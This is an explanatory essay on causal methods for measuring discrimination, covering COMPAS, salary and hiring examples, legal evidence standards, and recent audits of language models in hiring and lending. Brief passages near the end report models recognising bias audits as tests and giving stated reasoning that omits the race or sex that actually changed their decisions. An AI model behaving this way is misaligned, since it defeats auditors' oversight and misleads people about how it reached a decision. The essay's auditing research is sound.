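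Matching people on the wrong feature can suggest discrimination where there is none. In a simplified version of an example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a company scores applicants only on how well they prepared for the interview. Applicants also take an aptitude test that reflects their preparation, but men get one extra point for reasons linked to age. If a man and a woman both get 5 on the test, his preparation is 4 and hers is 5, so the company gives her the higher score. An analyst who matched applicants by test result would conclude that the company discriminates against men, although it does not consider sex.

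### The racial gap in the COMPAS data

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) applies the distinction between effects to COMPAS, the program used in Broward County to predict reoffending. Their earlier paper described the nine-point racial gap as a difference in high-risk classifications. In the 2023 paper, the gap is about 8 points in actual reoffending and about 17.5 points in the program's predictions, so the nine-point figure probably refers to reoffending.

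They divide both gaps into a direct part, an indirect part that comes through earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, and a spurious part due to differences in age and sex. The table gives each part in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error. Parts with positive values widen the gap.

| Part of the gap | Actual reoffending | COMPAS predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 |
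| Indirect | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 |
| Spurious | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 |
| Sum | 8.2 | 17.5 |

Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that allows predictions to differ between racial groups only because of age and sex. On that assumption, they conclude that the direct part of the difference violates the disparate treatment doctrine and the indirect part violates the disparate impact doctrine. They find no violation in the spurious part, which is about as large in the predictions as in actual reoffending.

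The first conclusion is doubtful. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that race is not one of the 137 questions behind the COMPAS score. By Plečko and Bareinboim's own definition, race cannot directly affect the output of a program that does not receive it. The 6 points probably come from answers that the data set leaves out, such as whether a parent has been in jail. The effect is "direct" only in the sense that it does not pass through any recorded variable. Unless somebody chose those questions as stand-ins for race, this part of the gap looks more like disparate impact than disparate treatment.

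The same problem affects Plečko and Bareinboim's analysis of US government salaries in 2018 census data. Men earned about $14,000 a year more than women, and Plečko and Bareinboim attribute $9,980 of that to a direct effect, which they call evidence of disparate treatment. That figure includes the effect of every difference between women and men that is missing from the data, and it covers the decisions of many managers.

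The indirect part of the COMPAS gap could support a claim only under a law that recognizes disparate impact. Title VII does, but it covers employment, not criminal courts. Under the constitutional rule in *Washington v. Davis*, unequal results are not enough without a discriminatory purpose. Although the imagined court allowed the spurious part, a man who got a higher score because of his sex might have a separate complaint, since sex is also a protected attribute.

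Mahajan divides a different gap, using a new model trained on the COMPAS data and comparing only Black and white people. The model is 32.6 percentage points more likely to predict reoffending for a Black person than for a white person. Of this gap, 15.4 points are direct, 7.1 indirect and 10.1 spurious. "Disparate treatment" describes the direct part better here, because the model appears to use race as an input. But the figures describe Mahajan's model, not the program that the courts use.

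### Who decides which paths are acceptable

Path-specific fairness seems like a natural compromise because it can forbid the direct path and the path through a proxy while allowing the path through experience. It would find the bias in the startup's salaries and could accept the Berkeley admissions. But somebody has to classify every path as acceptable or unacceptable. With k paths there are 2^k possible rules, so the hiring program, with its three paths, has eight. Disparate treatment law settles only that the direct path is unacceptable, so four rules remain possible.

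Plečko and Bareinboim write that social consensus and legal requirements usually determine which paths count as business necessity. In the COMPAS example, they had to invent a court to make the decision, and they call the choice "arbitrary". They then built predictors under four rules, which allowed differences due to age and sex, differences due to criminal records, both or neither. Allowing neither gave the smallest gap between the racial groups, but also the least accurate and worst calibrated predictions. Allowing both gave the largest gap and the best calibration, but these results don't establish which rule is right.

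They also propose that the effect along any path a court allows should be the same in the predictions as in the actual outcome. If a court accepted the use of criminal records, for example, COMPAS could reproduce the indirect effect of 5.1 points but should not increase it to 7.7. The margins of error overlap slightly, so the excess could be due to chance. The rule is a sensible safeguard against exaggerating a real difference, but it assumes that the recorded outcome is accurate. If police arrest some groups more readily, the rule preserves that bias.

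In an employment case, a judge decides what counts as necessary under disparate impact. Necessity is no defence to disparate treatment, so the employer cannot justify a direct path by showing that it improves predictions. A path-specific test that excuses paths because they are necessary is therefore mostly a test for disparate impact.

For disparate treatment alone, the list of forbidden paths is shorter, containing only the direct path and any path through an input that the employer used as a substitute for the attribute. Whether a path through hobbies or home address belongs on the list depends on how closely that input tracks the attribute and why the employer chose it. The employer's analysts should not have the final say, because they could clear almost any program by labelling every mediator as acceptable.

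## Whether the causal graph can be known well enough

Even if a court settled which paths count, the parties could still disagree about how large the effect along them is. In the dismissal example, reversing one arrow changed the total effect from about 0.086 to zero. A causal finding usually depends on several such choices, and only some of them can be checked against records of past decisions.

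| Assumption | How it could fail in hiring | Can records of past decisions reveal the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The data include the right variables | The program also reads the text of CVs, which the auditor never sees | Rarely; a list of the program's inputs can |
| The arrows point the right way | The analyst treats neighbourhood as a cause of race, when race affects where people live | Sometimes; knowing which came first helps more |
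| The missing arrows are really absent | The graph has no arrow from sex to college, but some colleges favoured men | Sometimes |
| No unmeasured confounding | Family connections help people gain experience and also sway the manager | Usually not |
| The equations have the right form (for counterfactuals about individuals) | A woman with more experience than most women would not have had more than most men | No, even with experiments |

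An arrow in a causal graph allows one variable to influence another directly but does not require it, so a graph with an arrow from sex to the decision is compatible with an employer who ignores sex. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the assumptions are in the missing arrows, because an analyst who leaves one out is claiming that one variable certainly has no direct influence on another.

An analyst can test some of these claims. If sex affects hiring only through experience, and nothing else confounds the two, the employer should hire women and men with the same experience at the same rate. If it doesn't, the graph is wrong. But many graphs can pass the same test. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three variables. The chain A → B → C, the reversed chain, and a graph in which B causes both A and C all have the same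 testable consequence, that A and C are unrelated among people with the same value of B. With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, so nobody can examine them all.

### When the data leave the answer open

A causal quantity is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also agree on that quantity. Finding two such models that disagree proves that it is not identifiable. Makhlouf and colleagues describe an algorithm called ID that checks whether the effect of an intervention is identifiable. It takes a graph and returns either a formula for the effect or the reason no formula exists. But most of the causal criteria they associate with disparate treatment are counterfactual, so the analyst first has to build a larger graph that joins the actual and imagined worlds.

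Plečko and Bareinboim give an example in which the total effect is identifiable and the indirect effect is not. In hiring terms, A is sex (1 for men), M is 1 for applicants with a professional certificate, and K is 1 for the half of applicants who have good connections, which nobody recorded. The first model is

P(M = 1) = 0.2 + 0.4A + 0.4K

P(Ŷ = 1) = 0.1A + 0.7M + 0.1K

Connections (K) help people get certificates (M) and get hired (Ŷ), so K is a hidden confounder of M and Ŷ. The employer hires 71 percent of men and 33 percent of women. Nothing confounds the effect of sex on hiring, so the total effect is 38 points in every model that fits these data and this graph.

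In the published example, the two models have indirect effects of 28 and 4 percent, but the numbers contain a slip. The first model gives the favourable outcome to 33 percent of the baseline group and the second gives it to 39 percent, so data would tell them apart. A different second model repairs the example. Suppose only the treatment of women with certificates changes:

| | Hired, no connections | Hired, good connections | Hired overall |
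|---|---|---|---|
| Women with certificates, first model | 70% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Women with certificates, second model | 10% | 100% | 77.5% |

A quarter of the women with certificates lack connections, so both rows have the same overall rate. Since K is not in the records, the two models produce identical data. In both models, the share of women with a certificate would have been 40 percentage points higher had they been men. In the first model, a certificate adds 70 points to anyone's chances, so the indirect effect is 0.4 × 70 = 28 points. In the second, it adds 10 points for women without connections and 90 for women with them, or 50 on average, so the indirect effect is 0.4 × 50 = 20 points.

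Their other example needs no hidden confounder. It returns to the startup that gives men a bonus of 1 but has better-performing women, where performance was W = −A + U_W and salary was Y = A + W + U_Y. Plečko and Bareinboim replace the first equation with

W = −A + (−1)^A U_W

Nothing changes for women, but the effect of U_W on performance is now reversed for men. Because U_W follows a bell curve centred on zero, men's performance has the same distribution as before, and so does everything else in the data. The graph is also the same.

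The woman from before with U_W = 2 and U_Y = 0 earns 2. Under the original model, she would also have earned 2 as a man. Under the new one, her performance as a man would have been −1 − 2 = −3, and with the bonus she would have earned −2. The salaries are therefore counterfactually fair under the original model and very unfair under the new one. In Silva's test-score example, ρ is the unknown correlation between how a person would do as a woman and as a man. The two models correspond to its extremes, with ρ = 1 in the original and ρ = −1 in the new one.

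A correlation of −1 is hard to believe, because it means that the best women would have been the worst men, but any correlation below 1 makes the salaries counterfactually unfair. The direct effect depends less on this correlation, because a woman whose performance stays at 2 would earn 3 in both models if the executive treated her as a man.

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this problem is general. If the attribute affects the outcome through any mediator, data and a complete, correct graph are not enough to verify counterfactual fairness, even without hidden confounders. Verifying it also requires stronger assumptions about the equations. They conclude that this takes knowledge "orders of magnitude stronger" than drawing a graph does.

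Kusner and colleagues offer a partial answer. If the graph is right, a predictor that uses only non-descendants of the attribute is counterfactually fair by construction. This helps someone building a new program, but not an auditor judging an existing one. It also requires further assumptions unless the non-descendants are recorded variables, and their own law school data contained no such variables. Their Level 3 method instead uses errors calculated from assumed equations. For the startup, that error is W + A, which equals U_W in the original model. In the new model, it is 2 for the woman and would have been −2 for her as a man, so a predictor based on it would be unfair.

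### Sorting variables instead of drawing every arrow

Plečko and Bareinboim propose an alternative, the standard fairness model, which requires less knowledge than a full causal graph. It has four parts: the protected attribute, the outcome, the confounders and the mediators. The analyst classes each remaining variable as a mediator if the protected attribute may influence it, and as a confounder otherwise. In the COMPAS data, age and sex are confounders, while juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge are mediators. The analyst does not have to decide whether juvenile offences affect the current charge, or draw any other arrow within a group. With ten variables, eight need sorting, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible groupings, compared with 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs.

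The model also allows the attribute to be correlated with the confounders for unknown reasons. In the COMPAS data, for example, race is correlated with both age and sex for reasons that can't be determined from the records. But the model does not allow other hidden confounders, such as personal connections that affect both certificates and hiring.

If these assumptions hold, the sorting is enough to identify the average total, direct, indirect and spurious effects. The analyst can calculate all four for everyone or for one racial group, and all but the spurious effect for people with the same confounder values, such as 30-year-old women. A complete causal graph would give the same answers. Neither the sorting nor a complete graph is generally enough to identify effects on a particular individual or on people with a particular record, which are the effects that counterfactual fairness concerns.

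One comparison for people with a particular record is still possible, and it is close to what disparate treatment law asks. For women with a given record, the direct effect of treating them as men while leaving that record alone is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, same record) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, same record)

Both rates can be estimated from the data if enough men and women have the same record. Using the formula doesn't require guessing what the women's careers would have been like if they had been men.

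Misclassifying a variable can also distort the direct effect less than the total effect. Suppose two experts disagree about whether neighbourhood is a confounder or a mediator in the dismissal example. Their total effects are 0.086 and zero. But both would calculate the direct effect by comparing dismissal rates within neighbourhoods, so both would get 0.144 for teachers with A = 1, as before.

### Testing a graph against hidden confounders

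Hidden confounding is harder to handle, because sorting the recorded variables cannot remove it. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) examines how unfair a predictor could become if the graph had missed some confounding. The method follows earlier research on smoking and lung cancer, in which scientists calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the link, and experts then judged whether such a factor was plausible.

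The method has four steps:

1. Assume that there is no hidden confounding, fit the equations to the data and build a predictor from the errors, as in the Level 3 method.
2. Refit the equations on the assumption that the errors for different variables have a correlation of p, as they would if a hidden factor affected both.
3. Use the new equations to work out what each person's record would have been with a different race.
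4. Run the original predictor on the actual and counterfactual records, and average the squared differences between its predictions.

The result is zero if the predictor is counterfactually fair. The analyst repeats the last three steps for different values of p.

Kilbertus and colleagues tried this on the law school data, with a graph in which race affects college grades and LSAT scores, and grades also affect LSAT scores. Unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, stayed fairly level between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. They suspect that the first rise comes from a small error in the form of the equations and the second from numerical problems. A second experiment used a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organization, and it showed a similar pattern. In both experiments, the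 predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors at every level of confounding they tried.

That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because, for the ordinary predictors, Kilbertus and colleagues measured how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much they changed when race changed. A predictor can differ from the fair one simply because it is more accurate.

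The hidden factors in these experiments also link grades to test scores, or one kind of satisfaction to another, but they never link race to anything. If all the relationships were linear, this kind of confounding would not make the predictor unfair, because changing a student's race would shift grades and test scores by the average gaps in the data, whatever the value of p, and the predictor already removes those gaps. But the direct effect of race on test scores would change with p, so an analysis of disparate treatment needs sensitivity tests for the direct effect in particular. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects when there are hidden confounders.

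When a program makes the final decision, an auditor may be able to rule out hidden confounding of that decision. A manager can respond to an applicant's connections without writing them down, but a program can respond only to its inputs. An auditor who has all the inputs can calculate the program's response exactly, without a causal graph of the applicants' lives. This advantage disappears when the data omit some inputs, as the COMPAS data do.

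### Ranges instead of single numbers

When an effect is not identifiable, an analyst can report the smallest and largest values compatible with the data. *PC-Fairness* describes a way to do this for any path-specific effect. The analyst divides people into types according to how each variable would respond to its causes. For the certificate there are four types: people who would have one as either sex, as neither, only as a man or only as a woman. The analyst then searches for the smallest and largest effects that any shares of these types could produce while matching the data. If the effect is identifiable, the two values are equal.

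The hiring example with certificates shows how wide such a range can be. In the first model, the direct effect is 10 points. The range that the data alone allow depends on a comparison between two hypothetical cases. If everyone were a man, 71 percent would get the job. In the second case, everyone remains a man but has the certificates they would have had as a woman. If nobody would have a certificate only as a woman, 40 percent of people lose theirs in the second case, and the data do not show how the employer would treat them without one.

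- At worst, the employer would have hired all of them with a certificate and would hire none without it. The hiring rate falls to 31 percent.
- At best, they include the 11 percent of people who were rejected despite having a certificate, and the employer would hire everyone in the group without one. The rate rises to 82 percent.

Subtracting the women's actual rate of 33 percent gives a direct effect between −2 and 49 points. If some people would have a certificate as a woman but not as a man, the range widens to between −24 and 67 points. Even with unlimited data, an auditor could not tell whether this employer favours men or women when certificates are held fixed.

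Ranges for individuals are often wider still. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (2021) deals with programs that learn by trial and error what to offer each person. It fills in the unknown parts of a counterfactual record with their least and most favourable values. For the earlier hiring program, S = 5E + 3H + 4A, this would mean scoring a rejected woman as a man with the least and the most experience and hobby points he might plausibly have had. If experience could range from 4 to 10 years and hobby points from 1 to 5, his score could range from 27 to 69. The cutoff is 40, so the range does not show whether he would have got the job.

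Reporting a wide range is honest, and it lets a court see that the finding depends on something other than the data. A range entirely above zero is much more persuasive than a single estimate, because it means the effect is positive in every model that fits the data and the graph.

### Several graphs at once

Another approach lets rival experts keep their own causal models. *When Worlds Collide* (2017), by the researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, trains a predictor to be approximately fair under several hand-drawn models at once. For example, suppose two experts agree that male applicants have two more years of experience on average. One says sex is the cause, because women more often interrupt their careers. The other says the firm happens to recruit men from colleges with older students.

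Suppose a program gives w points for each year of experience and ignores sex. Changing an applicant's sex from female to male adds 2w points under the first model and none under the second. To be exactly fair under both models, the program must ignore experience (w = 0). If the experts can tolerate a difference of 4 points, w can be as high as 2, compared with 5 in the original program. This compromise protects applicants if either expert is right, but not if both are wrong.

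Newer methods use software to propose the graphs. Valério and colleagues draw 100 random samples from the data, with replacement, and run a search program on each to find the graphs that fit best. They keep every graph consistent with the analyst's stated assumptions. For each graph, they calculate how many negative predictions would become positive if the protected attribute changed, and they report the average and a 95 percent interval.

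The first test of the method used synthetic data with a protected attribute A and two features. The table gives the results for a simple predictor that uses only the two features.

| What the analyst assumes | Negative predictions that switch | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0–60% |
| A comes before both features | 57.9% | 50–67% |
| A does not directly affect the first feature | 0.4% | 0–7% |
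| A does not directly affect the second feature | 18.4% | 0–59% |

All four rows use the same data, but the audit finds serious unfairness under one assumption and almost none under another, with a fairly narrow interval in both cases. The interval measures only how much the estimate varies across graphs under a given assumption. If the assumption is wrong, every graph contains the same error, and the result can look precise when it is far from the truth.

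Valério and colleagues also trained three predictors of reoffending on the COMPAS data, without race as an input. They assumed that race, age and sex come before all other variables and do not affect one another. Changing white defendants to Black, along with everything the graphs treat as an effect of race, turned between 27 and 42 percent of the predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending. The intervals were narrow, and one ran from 28.8 to 28.8 percent. They understate the uncertainty because all the graphs assumed linear equations and no hidden confounders, and the intervals do not include error from either assumption. Because the predictors never received race, these effects operate through criminal records and are more relevant to disparate impact than to disparate treatment.

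In census data on income, the audit found no clear discrimination against women until Valério and colleagues specified which variables come first in the causal order. It then found unfairness with high confidence. This use of outside knowledge is sensible, since income-related facts such as occupation do not cause a person's sex, but it means the conclusion came partly from the assumptions.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) searches for causal graphs that fit the data, discards those that conflict with expert knowledge, and estimates a range for the effect by simulating many possible values under each remaining graph. Unlike the method of Valério and colleagues, this one allows hidden confounders and does not assume linear equations, but it requires categorical data. For COMPAS scores, they report a positive spurious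 effect of being African-American rather than of another race, and a negative direct effect of being old rather than young. Because the effect of race is spurious, it is not evidence that anyone used race.

The method combines the graphs by putting the simulated values from all of them into one list and cutting off the extremes. If there are 50 candidate graphs, each supplies 2 percent of the values, but a 95 percent interval drops 2.5 percent at each end. The interval could exclude every value from the correct graph. A court would learn more from seeing the results for each graph separately.

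### What a court could accept

In US law, the plaintiff has to persuade the court that discrimination is more likely than not, and that burden stays with her even after the employer has given its reasons. If two experts present equally plausible graphs and only one shows discrimination, she has not met the burden. The standard can be hard to meet when a finding depends on many assumptions. With five independent assumptions, each 85 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 0.85⁵, or 44 percent. Courts do not do this calculation, and a finding may survive a false assumption, but an employer's lawyer can challenge each assumption separately.

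However, the employer cannot win just by pointing out that a graph might be incomplete. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), Black employees of North Carolina's agricultural extension service used regressions to show that they earned less than white employees with the same education, tenure and job title. The Supreme Court said that leaving out variables normally affects how much weight an analysis deserves, not whether a court may consider it. It also faulted the defendants for saying that many factors influence salaries without showing that those factors explained the gap. The same reasoning would require an employer to name the missing confounder and offer some evidence of its effect. This would be fair because the employer usually knows more than the plaintiff about how it makes decisions. Binkyte and colleagues stress that proof of causation is fair only if both sides have access to the relevant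 evidence.

Before a jury hears any of this, the judge has to decide whether the expert may testify. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods and the expert has applied those methods reliably. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges can ask whether a method can be tested and has been, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, and whether specialists generally accept it.

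Causal inference as a field does reasonably well on these questions because researchers in medicine and economics use it routinely, but a particular graph is easier to challenge. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so. An expert who leaves out an arrow from race to knowledge, as in the law school graph, should expect to have to justify the omission with outside research. The error rate is also a problem, because the intervals in the COMPAS audit account for disagreement among graphs but not for the chance that all of them are wrong.

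Some causal criteria would be easier to test in court than others. A claim that a program is counterfactually unfair to one woman usually depends on what her career would have been like as a man, and no test can check the equations that claim relies on. A claim that an employer treats women worse than men with the same record needs fewer assumptions. The opposing party can test it by adding a variable or reclassifying a mediator as a confounder, and the court can see whether the finding changes.

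## What experiments that change the attribute have found

Sending an employer the same application twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's, is a more direct test of disparate treatment than any analysis of past records. Because the experimenter chooses the name, nothing in an applicant's past can influence both the name and the decision. The test also doesn't require a causal graph of how sex or race affects schooling and careers, since the rest of the application stays the same.

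Researchers who have only past records must compare similar people. For example, Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, pair each loan applicant with the most financially similar applicant from the other group. They state that they do not claim causal validity for these pairs. Two similar applicants may still differ in something nobody recorded, which cannot happen with two copies of one file that differ only in the attribute.

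Let s be the name on a file and m everything else in it. For each file, the experiment measures

Ŷ(s = Greg, m) − Ŷ(s = Jamal, m)

These experiments measure a controlled direct effect, which is close to what the court asked about in *Carson*. They avoid the objection that nobody can change a person's race, because they change only what the decision-maker perceives. But they leave out any effect of race or sex on the applicant's education and career, so a program can pass this test and still violate counterfactual fairness.

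### Fictitious job applicants

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, randomly giving each a typically white or typically Black name. Résumés with white names received 50 percent more callbacks. According to a summary by the research network J-PAL, better résumés received 30 percent more callbacks than weaker ones when they had white names, but no significant increase when they had Black names.

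In a much larger experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Giving applicants a typically Black name lowered the chance that a company would contact them by 2.1 percentage points on average. This gap varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so it was about 4 points at a company one standard deviation above the average and close to zero at a company one below it. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts.

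Kline and colleagues also identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should keep false accusations to about 5 percent of the companies named, or roughly one. For sex, the average gap was too small to distinguish from zero, but it hid differences between companies, whose gaps had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some companies favoured women and others favoured men, as J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* explains.

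### Testers in court

Testers pose as applicants to find out how a business treats different groups. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a company told a Black tester that it had no vacant apartments and told a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court let the Black tester sue even though she never meant to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing.

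Job testers have had mixed results in court. In 1994, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected two Black testers' claims against an employment agency, partly because the testers had lied about themselves and did not want the jobs. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the Seventh Circuit allowed testers to sue under Title VII but not under Section 1981.

These rulings concern who may sue. A real applicant can also use testers' experiences as evidence of how the defendant treats people. In the housing case *Richardson v. Howard* (1983), the Seventh Circuit called such evidence a major resource against discrimination. An invented applicant cannot sue, so large résumé experiments are more useful to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, when it decides which companies to investigate.

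### One file, two names

A manager who received the same CV under two names would probably notice, so audits of human employers compare averages. They cannot show how a particular manager would have treated the same applicant under another name. An experimenter testing a program can submit the same file under both names and observe both decisions.

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 files through a hiring program, first with typically white names and then with typically Black names. The numbers in this example are invented.

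| | Advanced with Black name | Rejected with Black name |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced with white name** | 350 | 50 |
| **Rejected with white name** | 50 | 550 |

The program advances 400 files under each set of names, so the net effect is (50 − 50) / 1,000 = 0. Yet changing the name changed 100 decisions, 50 in each direction. The program might prefer white names for sales jobs and Black names for warehouse jobs. Applicants of both races would then lose jobs because of race, and Title VII protects each of them as an individual.

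If the changes were instead 70 in favour of white names and 30 in favour of Black names, the net effect would be 4 percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired decisions, uses only the files whose outcome changed. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, it calculates

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (40 − 1)² / 100 = 15.2

If the names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

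The 50–50 result is harder to interpret, because many language models can give different answers when asked the same question again. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, had a model make decisions about 16 invented patients and repeated every case ten times without changing anything. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7 percent of the time. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. If the hiring program changed 95 of its 1,000 decisions when the auditor reran the files under the same names, the 100 changes in the table would be weak evidence that race mattered.

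But a real effect can also hide behind this noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision with one run under each name,

expected share of changed decisions = average disagreement between reruns under the same name + δ²

where δ is the effect of the name on the chance of approval. Suppose a file has a 50 percent chance of approval under one name and 60 percent under another. Reruns disagree 50 percent of the time under the first name and 48 percent under the second, for an average of 49 percent. Switching names changes the decision 50 percent of the time. A ten-point effect therefore adds only one point to the share of changed decisions.

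The auditor can do better by checking the direction of the changes within each type of job. If all 50 changes for sales jobs favoured white names, chance could not plausibly explain them. The auditor can also run each file many times under each name and compare approval rates.

### Hiring decisions by language models

Studies from 2023 and 2024 disagreed about whether language models favoured or penalized minority applicants. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. The table shows five of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured white names.

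| Model | Gap in percentage points | "Yes" only for the white name | "Yes" only for the Black name | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

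GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names. Gao and colleagues say its gap is larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points, but it is almost the same as the 2.1 points Kline and colleagues report. Seven of the other 13 models clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. The remaining six had smaller gaps in the same direction, which chance could explain given the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

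Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias changed its direction. This is plausible, but the panel includes only one model from before 2024, so it is weak evidence of a general shift.

GPT-oss-120b has almost no net gap, yet its answers differed between the two profiles in 2,803 pairs, the same pattern as in the invented example. Gao and colleagues ran the models at their least random setting and treat the answers as deterministic, but Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a model running on a company's servers still gave inconsistent answers at that setting. Without reruns under the same name, nobody can tell how many of the 2,803 differences were related to race.

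In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million short summaries of résumés, changing the names on them to ones associated with eight combinations of race and sex. Two of the same models then scored applicants from the summaries. When the scoring models saw only the sentence on how well the applicant suited the job, no group did consistently better, but changing the name moved an applicant across a typical cutoff about 9 or 10 percent of the time. Nghiem and colleagues call this a violation of counterfactual fairness.

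Reruns in the same experiments suggest that the changes in wording are weaker evidence of disparate treatment than they first appear. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where changing the name greatly altered the wording, repeating the request with the same name also greatly altered it. Much of the instability is therefore arbitrary, which is a good reason not to trust such a system but not evidence that it responds to race.

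Details in the prompt can also produce a gap. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real résumés from information technology workers, with instructions not to discriminate. Gaps were small with a simple prompt. When the prompt also included a description of the employer from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. Asking for written reasoning first removed the gap, but telling the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back. Across all the paper's tests, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black or female applicants.

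Karvonen and Marks also read the reasoning Claude 4 Sonnet gave for 63 résumés where its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex. Neither race nor sex appeared in that reasoning, so a court that relied on the model's stated reasons would have missed the effect revealed by swapping those attributes.

Newer models did better in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white names and other groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The difference in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white job applicants was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities in their data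 to check the method, which recovered a large one almost exactly but could not reliably detect the smallest.

Vohra and Ravikiran found little bias, which is consistent with what Karvonen and Marks found with simple prompts. Because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, their result is weak evidence of how the same models would behave with a company's own instructions.

Vohra and Ravikiran designed the study to check a finding from *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests how models distribute charitable aid. In that test, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some minorities when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find that reversal in hiring, lending or medicine. The order of the list mattered at least as much as race, with the applicant at the top gaining about a tenth of a place.

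Vohra and Ravikiran also show how a model might pass by detecting the test. When four applications differed only in name, the models always ranked them equally, and when asked afterwards, they called the request a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. But the models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect identical qualifications rather than detection of the test. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models volunteered that it was a test only 2 percent of the time.

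### Why men can get higher salaries and fewer interviews

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the finding that recent models favour women. Five models suggested salaries for 2,484 résumés, each prepared in twelve versions. All five suggested higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent on average.

However, the versions differed in more than names and pronouns. Women's résumés contained phrases such as "people manager", while men's had phrases such as "technical lead". Keita and colleagues tested the effects of the phrases and the gender markers separately, using 300 résumés and four of the models. They told each model to act once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The male phrases raised salaries in all eight combinations of model and role. With the phrases held fixed, a man's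 name, title and pronouns raised salaries significantly in only four.

This resolves part of the conflict, because GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' experiment, showed no significant preference for men here once the wording was the same. But a DeepSeek model in the ordinary recruiter role still suggested 1.5 percent higher pay for men, while another DeepSeek model had favoured women for interviews by 2.1 points. A company could use one system that helps women get interviews and another that lowers their pay, and Title VII would treat these as separate decisions.

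### Loans and medical advice

Swapping the name on an application doesn't change the address, which may also suggest race. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the neighbourhood. They paired each of 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with large minority populations with a copy that placed the same applicant in a mostly white area of similar income. The applications gave the percentage of minority residents in the area but not the applicant's race.

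Three of the four small open models tested rejected the same application more often when it came from a minority area. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, rejecting about 55 percent of applications from Hispanic areas of New York and 34 percent of the same applications from white areas. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in decisions. But when it rejected both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority area, which could leave that applicant with more to fix before reapplying.

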